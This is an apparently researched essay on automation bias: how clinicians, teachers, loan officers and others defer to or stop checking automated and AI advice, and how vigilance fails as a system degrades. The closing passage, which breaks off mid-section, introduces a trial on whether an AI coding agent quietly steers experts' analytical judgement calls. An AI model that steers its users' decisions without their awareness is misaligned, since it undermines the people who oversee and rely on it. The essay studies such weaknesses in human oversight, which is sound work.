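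The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because complacency in monitoring and deference to a diagnosis are different behaviours. Even with no other tasks, a doctor may find it laborious to check whether a diagnosis fits twenty test results, whereas a pilot can easily watch a gauge. Lyell and Coiera also warned that few of the experiments they reviewed had tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

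Mental effort doesn't fully explain why people follow wrong advice either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested its effect by having medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system with correct alerts, wrong alerts or none. Some cases were more complex, and some students were interrupted. Wrong alerts produced both omission and commission errors, and correct alerts prevented many mistakes, but neither complexity nor interruptions changed the size of the bias. Perhaps the interruptions were too mild to have an effect. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that preventing interruptions is enough for staff to catch the software's mistakes.

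Some evidence also comes from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on the use of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10 per cent. Their detection rate was therefore about 75 per cent, which is better than the doctor's 40 per cent in the example but not reassuring, because treatment for atrial fibrillation includes blood thinners.

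### Pathologists and a cell-counting program

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the share is too low, the test may miss a mutation. Counting cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists do this by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later they saw the same images with a real AI system's estimates. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one common kind of DNA test.

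The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of these, they moved to the AI's side of the 25 per cent line. The move corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 introduced mistakes by all 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. The rate would be higher if they divided by only the estimates where the AI was on the wrong side of the line.

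By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but it made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Both results can hold because an estimate can improve without crossing the line, as when an expert moves from 45 to 35 per cent and the truth is 30. A small change can also make a correct answer wrong, as when an expert moves from 26 to 24 per cent and the truth is 27.

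That also suggests a weakness in the 7 per cent figure. Estimates by eye are inconsistent, and an expert re-examining the same image two weeks later without AI would sometimes give an estimate on the other side of the cutoff. Rosbach and colleagues did not have a group repeat the task unaided, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency that happened to agree with the AI.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Negative consultations were equally common with and without it, at 19 in 280 each. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But with only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread in both, the difference could be due to chance.

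The evidence that time pressure increased the AI's influence is better. For answers on a scale, researchers measure influence with the weight of advice:

> weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

An expert who first estimates 20 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this formula whose values always lie between 0 and 1, and found an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Weights near 0.5 are reasonable when two independent judges are about equally good. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although not as far.

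A countdown on each image creates artificial time pressure. A hospital pathologist has to finish a tray of samples by the end of the day but can choose which ones to spend longer on.

### Physicians and a flawed chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians who knew about the weaknesses of language models would still follow the models' mistakes. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. Half the physicians received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had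 planted errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers for the quality of the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, without knowing which group was which. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

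The average understates the loss on the cases with flawed advice, because the other three cases had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was also voluntary, and about 70 per cent of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who didn't consult it could not have followed its flawed advice.

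Every participant in the trial had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. Qazi and colleagues have since tried behavioural nudges as a remedy with 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Would a wrong colleague mislead them as much?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to calling this result automation bias. They argued that wrong information misleads people wherever it comes from, and that a physician who read the same errors in a textbook or heard them from a consultant might have done just as badly. Older research gives the objection some support. Goddard describes an experiment by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues in which clinicians looked up answers in an online collection of medical evidence rather than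 receiving a machine's diagnosis. Many trusted information that led them to a wrong answer.

The trial cannot settle the objection, because its comparison group received correct advice from the same model. Researchers would have to give some physicians the identical flawed text and say that a colleague wrote it. If these physicians did as badly as those who believed that ChatGPT wrote it, the cause would be the errors themselves, not their attribution to a machine. A further group with no advice would show how much of the 14-point gap is harm from the flawed advice and how much is benefit from the correct advice.

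Researchers in other fields have compared advice from machines with advice from people, and the results mostly support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in which people made a decision about teachers with the help of a numerical prediction. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports that participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to follow it when they thought it came from an algorithm.

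Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also found little difference between the effects of AI and human advice. They showed people pictures of aircraft and asked them to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look, then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Among 236 participants from the US military academy at West Point, the rate of changing answers differed by less than half a percentage point between the two sources. Among 702 young members of the public, it differed by one point. Neither difference was statistically significant.

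The exception comes from Greek schools. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a version with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw a version with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues told half the teachers that a colleague had suggested the mark and the other half that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

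When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that, after adjustment, the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

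This is good evidence that a machine's name can add to the effect of wrong advice, at least in one direction, but also evidence that it adds only a little. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off. Nearly half of that error remained even when the suggestion carried a colleague's name, although the teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting to four. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it isn't clear how much of the 1.39 points is due to the suggested mark and how much to teachers' own ideas about marking.

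The teachers thought less of the AI than of the colleague, even when they deferred to the AI more. Among those who saw a harsh mark from the AI, teachers who rated its ability highly were more likely to leave the mark low. Goulas and colleagues think that perceived ability and responsibility explain over half of the effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have left the mark alone for another reason and then credited the AI with good judgement.

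For a hospital deciding whether to install a diagnostic model, the source of the effect may matter less than Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu suggest. A doctor asks a colleague about a few difficult cases, whereas software can offer an opinion on every case. Even if each wrong opinion does the same damage, the doctor may now see many more of them. A program can also repeat the same mistake with every doctor who uses it. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because warning doctors about machines will do little good if they find plausible wrong answers hard to ignore whatever the source.

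### Does experience protect?

In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied on the AI less. This fits the expectation that experts are harder to mislead because they have more knowledge to check advice against. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 to over 15 years' experience, and the weight they gave the AI fell by about 0.06 with each band. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it a little less. However, only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience, and people can rely on an AI less without catching more of its errors.

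The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes measured accuracy instead. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
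| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. These figures compare results under wrong advice with results under right advice, so they overstate the harm, as described above. They also don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, so part of the experts' advantage may be that they read mammograms better.

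An older analysis found that software can help less skilled readers of mammograms but hinder the most skilled. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, re-examined data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The software raised the detection of relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, but lowered the detection of 15 relatively difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six most skilled.

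A likely explanation is that the software tended to miss the difficult cancers. Less skilled readers would have missed these anyway, but skilled readers who would have found some of them might have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the image was clear, which is an omission error. However, the finding is based on six people, and the researchers drew the line between skilled and less skilled readers after analysing the data. The size of the loss is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points.

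These results are consistent if experience helps people notice wrong suggestions but also gives them more correct answers to lose when the software fails to flag a problem, because they would have found more such problems on their own. A hospital that relies on its senior radiologists as a safeguard should therefore check what they miss when using the software, as well as how often they overrule it.

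*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot. The students did not reliably recognize when the chatbot was helping them and when it was misleading them.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether military education protects people from following wrong advice by comparing the West Point cadets with members of the public of similar age who had been to university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the AI's recommendation, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent.

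Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to what they knew about the source, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in training.

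It is less clear that their education was the reason. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, where guessing between the two possible answers would get 50 per cent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so much of the public's switching may have been sensible. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. In addition, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

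In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether they earned more for accurate work. People's attitude to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, whereas those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions.

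Beck and colleagues could not randomly assign people's attitudes to AI, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as being more careful in general. People who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag errors. This finding is firmer because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. Agreeing with the AI was the quickest way to finish, and the extra work of correcting errors made it more tempting.

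### Rejecting good advice

People also often reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the public did so in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. If that is right, the cadets' education made them less likely to follow wrong advice without making them any better at using correct advice.

The 45 per cent figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easy trials each, and four-ninths of trials had AI advice, so about 524 easy trials had it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, whether or not the AI and the cadet disagreed. The advice was correct in about half of the 516, or 258, and the cadets were counted as rejecting it in 229. People who could identify three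 aircraft in four by themselves can't have disagreed with correct advice that often. In most of the 229, the cadet's first answer was probably already right, so there was no reason to change it.

There is better evidence of under-reliance in hospitals, where software warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them. Many alerts are technically correct but useless, such as a warning about an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken safely for years. Doctors are right to override those, so not every override is under-reliance, the reverse of automation bias.

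Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, tried to separate justified overrides from unjustified ones. Doctors in their study received about 157,000 alerts and overrode 52.6 per cent of them. The researchers examined a sample of the overrides and judged 53 per cent to be appropriate. By that estimate, doctors rightly dismissed about 28 of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismissed about 25.

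The averages hide a large difference between kinds of alert. Doctors overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about patients with weak kidneys, who may need a lower dose or a different drug. The researchers considered 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones, a difference that a hospital would have missed if it counted only overrides.

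## Why do people check less when the machine is usually right?

Doctors override many drug alerts, partly because so many are useless. By contrast, when a machine is usually right, people come to expect correct answers and stop looking for mistakes, so the share of its errors they catch can fall as its accuracy rises.

People may check less because their attention flags when there are few errors to find, or because experience has taught them that a check seldom finds any. Checking also takes time that they could spend on something else, so checking less may be a sensible choice rather than a lapse, at least while the machine stays accurate.

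### Attention

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to find out how long an airborne radar operator could work before starting to miss signals. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a pointer like a clock hand moved round a plain white face, one step a second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1 per cent of its roughly 1,200 movements, and the person watching had to report each skip.

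The task was easy, but people missed many more skips after the first half hour and kept missing them for the rest of the session. Those who took a 30-minute break at that point recovered fully.

Some participants also had to wait for a telephone call while they watched, which made their performance worse overall. The call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their performance then rose sharply. Warning another group about when to expect more skips had no effect. Shalev concludes that keeping up performance for long periods is beyond human capacity, but the improvement after the call suggests that capacity is only part of the explanation. People who had been missing skips could still see them once somebody gave them a reason to try.

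Mackworth's skips were brief as well as rare, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. But people still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, and the miss rate rose fourfold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that rarity also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. Real targets can be much rarer than those in most experiments. Of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America, only three or four are likely to have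 it.

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. People searching for rare targets were much more willing to say that nothing was there, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favoured striking results.

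Wanting more evidence before reporting a rare target is partly reasonable. Suppose a dark, blurred shape shows up in 80 per cent of bags that contain a weapon and in 10 per cent of bags that don't. If half of all bags contain a weapon, a bag with this shape has an 89 per cent chance of containing one. If only one bag in 100 does, the chance is about 7 per cent. A screener who lets bags with this shape through when weapons are that rare will usually be right, but will miss the few weapons they contain.

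The same reasoning applies when someone checks a machine's work, where the targets are the machine's errors. An odd-looking answer is probably a mistake if the machine is often wrong, but if it is almost always right, the answer is more likely to look odd for some other reason, such as the reviewer misreading the file.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of a machine's errors and still let fewer through, if the machine makes fewer errors. In some of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, miss rates rose from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent as targets became rare. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of the errors from a machine that is wrong half the time, and 40 per cent of those from a machine that is wrong once in 100 cases. Over 1,000 cases, 50 errors get past the reviewer with the first machine and 4 with the second. The reviewer is a weaker safeguard with the second machine,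 but the patients or borrowers are still much better off.

Boredom may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of images for some people and 50 per cent for the others. After a quarter of the images, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more Ts, and there was some evidence that minds wandered more when Ts were rare.

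The paper's title goes further than its evidence. Dewis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that mind wandering explains much of the effect but not all of it. Even that may be too strong. Each participant saw only one rate of targets, and the statistical models gave each participant a separate baseline for accuracy, which could account for much of the difference between the two groups and so make rarity look unimportant. Mind wandering also led people to report Ts that weren't there. If mind wandering were the main cause, people searching for rare targets should become worse at telling them from other things, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign of that.

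In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) connected this research to automation with an experiment in which people had to check a machine. Forty participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice the ones it missed.

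For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were catching substantially fewer of the system's failures than those in the alternating group.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was monitoring, with no steering or fuel to manage. These people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and the people who missed them had probably been attending to something else. This is the main evidence for the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency comes from competing tasks. An aircraft drifts off course soon after the pilot stops steering, whereas a pilot who stops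 watching a reliable automated system usually sees no ill effect, so it makes sense to give steering most of the attention.

Competition for attention is one cause of weak checking, but it explains the behavior of staff on a busy ward or a loan officer with a full inbox better than that of a radiologist alone with a screen. It can't be the only cause, because Mackworth's participants got worse even when they had nothing else to do, and people can defer to a diagnosis that is hard to check even when no other task distracts them.

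### What people learn from uneventful checks

The people in the 1993 experiment became complacent only after about 20 minutes, which suggests that they were learning what to expect from the system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* includes this kind of learning in its model. Someone who checks the machine and finds nothing wrong learns that the check was unnecessary, and is a little less likely to check next time. If they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, that seems to confirm that they didn't need to check.

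A check can find no error because the machine was right or because the reviewer missed its mistake. Both cases seem the same to the reviewer, so careless checking makes the machine look better than it is.

Suppose software misjudges 4 per cent of loan applications, and an officer who reads each file properly catches half of the errors. The officer finds two errors in every 100 applications. Encouraged by finding so few, the officer starts reading faster and catches only a quarter of them. Now the officer finds one error in every 100 applications and may conclude that the software has improved. That seems to justify reading even faster, although the software is as inaccurate as before.

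An unbroken run of good results is also weaker evidence than it feels. A machine that is wrong 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 100 cases in a row right. If a reviewer catches only half of its errors, the chance of finding none in 100 cases rises to 22 per cent. Some reviewers who find none would conclude that the machine doesn't make mistakes. With bank loans, they may not learn of the errors they missed until years later, if ever.

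Research on rare targets gives some independent support for the idea that people learn from uneventful cases. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted more towards answering "nothing there" when researchers told them after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that the person was right to report nothing, so it reminds them how seldom there is anything to find. In two of the experiments the paper describes, one on road hazards and the other on cancer cells, the shift appeared only with feedback.

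Most reviewers don't get an immediate verdict on each case, so Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate what happens at work. A check that finds nothing could still have a similar effect if the reviewer treats it as confirmation that the machine was right. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments was checking a machine's answers.

Learning from success also can't explain the whole of the 1993 result. Some participants in the constant-reliability group had a system that was constantly poor, so they had plenty of failures to learn from. Like the constantly good system, theirs never changed in reliability. The participants who stayed alert had a system that became better or worse every 10 minutes, so no one level of attention would have suited it for long. Predictability may therefore weaken monitoring, as accuracy does, and a machine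 that is usually right tends to be both predictable and accurate.

### When a check is worth its cost

Someone whose attention never wandered, and who knew exactly how often the machine was wrong, might still stop checking because it no longer paid. A check pays when:

> error rate × detection rate × loss from an error > cost of checking

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose an undetected error costs a bank £1,000, and a check costs £10 of an officer's time and catches half of the software's errors. If the software is wrong on 10 per cent of applications, a check prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.50 × £1,000 = £50, five times its cost. If the software is wrong on only 1 per cent, a check prevents an average loss of £5, half its cost. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2 per cent.

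An officer who follows this rule will check every application while the software is poor and none once it is good.

| Software | Does the officer check? | Errors that get through | Average cost per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong on 10% | Yes | 5% | £60 |
| Wrong on 1% | Yes | 0.5% | £15 |
| Wrong on 1% | No | 1% | £10 |
| Slips back to 10% | No | 10% | £100 |

The cost in the last column is the cost of any check plus the average loss from the errors that get through. When the software improves and the officer stops checking, the errors that get through fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The bank and its customers are better off even though the detection rate has dropped from 50 per cent to zero, so the detection rate alone is a misleading measure of how well the arrangement works.

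Checking less becomes a problem if the software later gets worse, for example because the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer or a supplier changes the format of the data. If the error rate returns to 10 per cent after the officer has stopped checking, all of those errors get through. That is twice as many as got through at the same error rate when the officer was checking.

Whether it was a mistake to stop checking depends on how likely such a slip is and how long it lasts. Not checking saves £5 per application while the software is good, but costs an extra £40 per application after it slips. It therefore costs more overall than checking everything if more than one-ninth of applications are processed while the software is bad. Stopping makes sense if the officer would notice a slip within a few days, but it may not if nobody would notice for a year.

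The officer also learns something from each check about how well the software is working, a benefit the rule leaves out. An officer who stops checking saves money on each application but loses the most direct way of finding out that the error rate has changed. Occasional checks provide some of this information, but slowly. Suppose the officer checks one application in 20 after the software's error rate has risen to 10 per cent. Since a check catches half of the errors, the officer will find about one error in every 20 checks, or one in every 400 applications. By then the software will have made about 40 errors, and about 39 will have got through. Finding one error might not alarm the officer, since even good software makes some.

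The rule also assumes that whoever does the check bears the loss from an error. In practice the officer spends the time, while most of the loss falls on the bank or the applicant. If the officer feels only a tenth of the loss, perhaps as embarrassment or a poor appraisal, an error counts for £100 rather than £1,000. The officer then finds checking worthwhile only if the software is wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. This officer would stop checking software with a 10 per cent error rate, even though each check would save £40 more than it cost. The officer isn't inattentive and may know the software's error rate accurately.

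Some evidence suggests that people respond to the effort and rewards involved. In the labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong suggestions when flagging an error meant having to correct it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal rather than equal. But when reward and rarity had opposite effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Raising the stakes for the reviewer would therefore probably help, but not enough to make a rare error as easy to catch as a common one.

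Attention and learning change the numbers used in the rule. If the officer's detection rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent because errors have become rare, a check on the good software prevents a loss of only £2.50, so there is even less reason to make it. The officer also has to estimate the error rate from past checks, which make it look lower than it is, and can therefore apply the rule correctly but still stop checking too early.

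### Do people notice when the machine gets worse?

Checking less is safe only if somebody notices when the machine gets worse and starts checking again. Hospitals often rely on clinicians to do this, but Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human vigilance is unreliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice by giving them an AI system that got steadily worse as they used it.

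The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats through headphones and classified each as normal or abnormal. They could see each sound as a moving graph and replay it as often as they liked. An AI system also gave an answer for each recording. Before the task began, the researchers told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate when its developers tested it.

In fact the researchers had set the AI's answers by hand. It was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also took the graph on the screen from a different recording, so it didn't match the sound. This gave the physicians another clue that something was badly wrong.

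Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half used commit-first review, in which they listened, gave an answer and said how confident they were before seeing the AI's answer. They could then change their own. Schlicker and colleagues expected the commit-first group to catch more of the AI's errors.

The participants' average accuracy fell from 81 per cent on the first ten recordings to 58 per cent on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so participants caught 58 per cent of its errors. Tossing a coin would have caught 50 per cent on average.

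The participants resisted the AI to some extent, or they would have scored zero on the last ten. They were also more accurate than the AI on the second and third sets. But on all three of these sets they did worse than the commit-first group had done before seeing the AI's answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants failed the first test when the AI was at its best, scoring 81 per cent when they could have scored 90 by copying it. They failed the second test as the AI got worse.

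When the researchers asked about the experiment afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. Asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed it getting worse. Participants' trust in the system, rated on a five-point scale, fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, although by the end the system was getting everything wrong.

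Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. Over the whole experiment the two groups were about equally accurate. On the last ten recordings, the commit-first group was right 52 per cent of the time, and the group that saw the AI's answer first was right 65 per cent of the time. That doesn't establish that committing first does harm. The effect of the AI's decline differed between the groups by more than chance would readily explain, but individual scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people. Given that spread, the gap of about 12 points on the last ten recordings could be anything from 2 points in the other direction to 27. The experiment is evidence against the idea that committing first is enough to protect people from a failing machine.

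A lack of checking also does not easily explain the commit-first group's results. Everyone in that group listened to each recording and gave an answer before learning the AI's answer, and their first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the start. On the last ten recordings, anyone who switched to the AI's answer went from a right answer to a wrong one, which is a negative consultation. These people had checked and then deferred, which is closer to what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias than to complacency.

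A possible explanation is that people in the commit-first group blamed themselves for at least some of their growing disagreement with the AI. As the AI got worse, they became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate.

At first it was reasonable to defer to the AI, just as it can be reasonable for a loan officer to defer to more accurate software. If the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, a physician who is right on 75 per cent of recordings and believes the AI is right on 96 per cent should expect to disagree with it on about 27 recordings in every 100, and to be wrong on 24 of those 27.

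The number of disagreements should have changed the physician's mind. On the last ten recordings, this physician would disagree with the AI about seven or eight times, instead of the expected three. If the AI were still 96 per cent accurate, the physician would have to be right less than a quarter of the time, far worse than guessing. It is much more likely that the AI's accuracy had fallen. But to notice this, the physician would have to count the disagreements and compare them with an expected number while concentrating on one heartbeat after another. Nothing in the task prompted them to do so, and the trials did not include the correct answers.

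The experiment has several limits. More than a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, and only 11 of the 48 were experienced doctors. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience on the results, but with so few experienced doctors they could easily have missed one. The participants also had only a heartbeat recording, the patient's age group and sex, and where on the chest the recording was made. A doctor with a real patient could take a history, measure blood pressure or order a scan, and would have more grounds for overruling the AI.

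Tiredness is unlikely to have caused any of the decline, even though every participant did the four sets in the same order, because the commit-first group's unaided accuracy stayed steady. A more serious problem is that the AI performed worst on the last ten recordings, which also had the mismatched graphs. Confusion over the graphs may explain part of the participants' poor results on those recordings, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the AI's errors.

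The experiment is also a weak test of what people learn from long experience with a good machine. The participants saw the AI perform well on only ten recordings, so most of their trust probably came from the 96 per cent figure. A doctor who had used an accurate system for months might trust it more and be slower to notice a failure. But that doctor would also know what normal disagreement with the system felt like, which the participants had almost no time to learn.

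Real failures may also be harder to spot. A system is more likely to become slightly worse overall, or much worse for one group of patients, than to drop from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, which is rare. A single doctor may see only a few patients from the affected group in a month. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for finding such failures, because they can compare results across many patients and are not treating anyone under time pressure.

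## When an AI agent does the analysis, do experts still make the judgement calls?

A judgement call is a choice between options that are each defensible on the evidence, such as whether to offer a business a smaller loan or ask for a guarantor. Researchers can't count errors in these choices as they can when a doctor or an AI labels a recorded heartbeat normal or abnormal, where only one answer is correct.

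A common proposal is to have a machine do the technical work while the expert makes the judgement calls. The machine is now often an AI agent, which can take actions, such as running code, as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code, does the calculations and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Fitts's list similarly gave calculation to machines and judgement to people. The proposal also has practical appeal because people can test code for mistakes, whereas a judgement call depends on the experience and values of whoever makes it.

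Some evidence suggests that people already work like this. Anthropic found that in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, people decided what to build and the agent decided how to build it. But Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

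A person can delegate a consequential task to an AI agent and still make the judgement calls. To find out whether experts make those calls themselves, researchers need to know what the experts would have chosen if the agent had favoured a different option.

### The farming cooperative

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial at Anthropic to answer this question. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment caused. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

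The cooperative subsidised an advice service that its member farms could choose to join. Its board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or close it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. Participants had to estimate the gain, say how uncertain the estimate was, and recommend what to do.

They faced four analytical choices before reaching the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the two options for each.

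| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to assess | Farms that enrolled | All member farms |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

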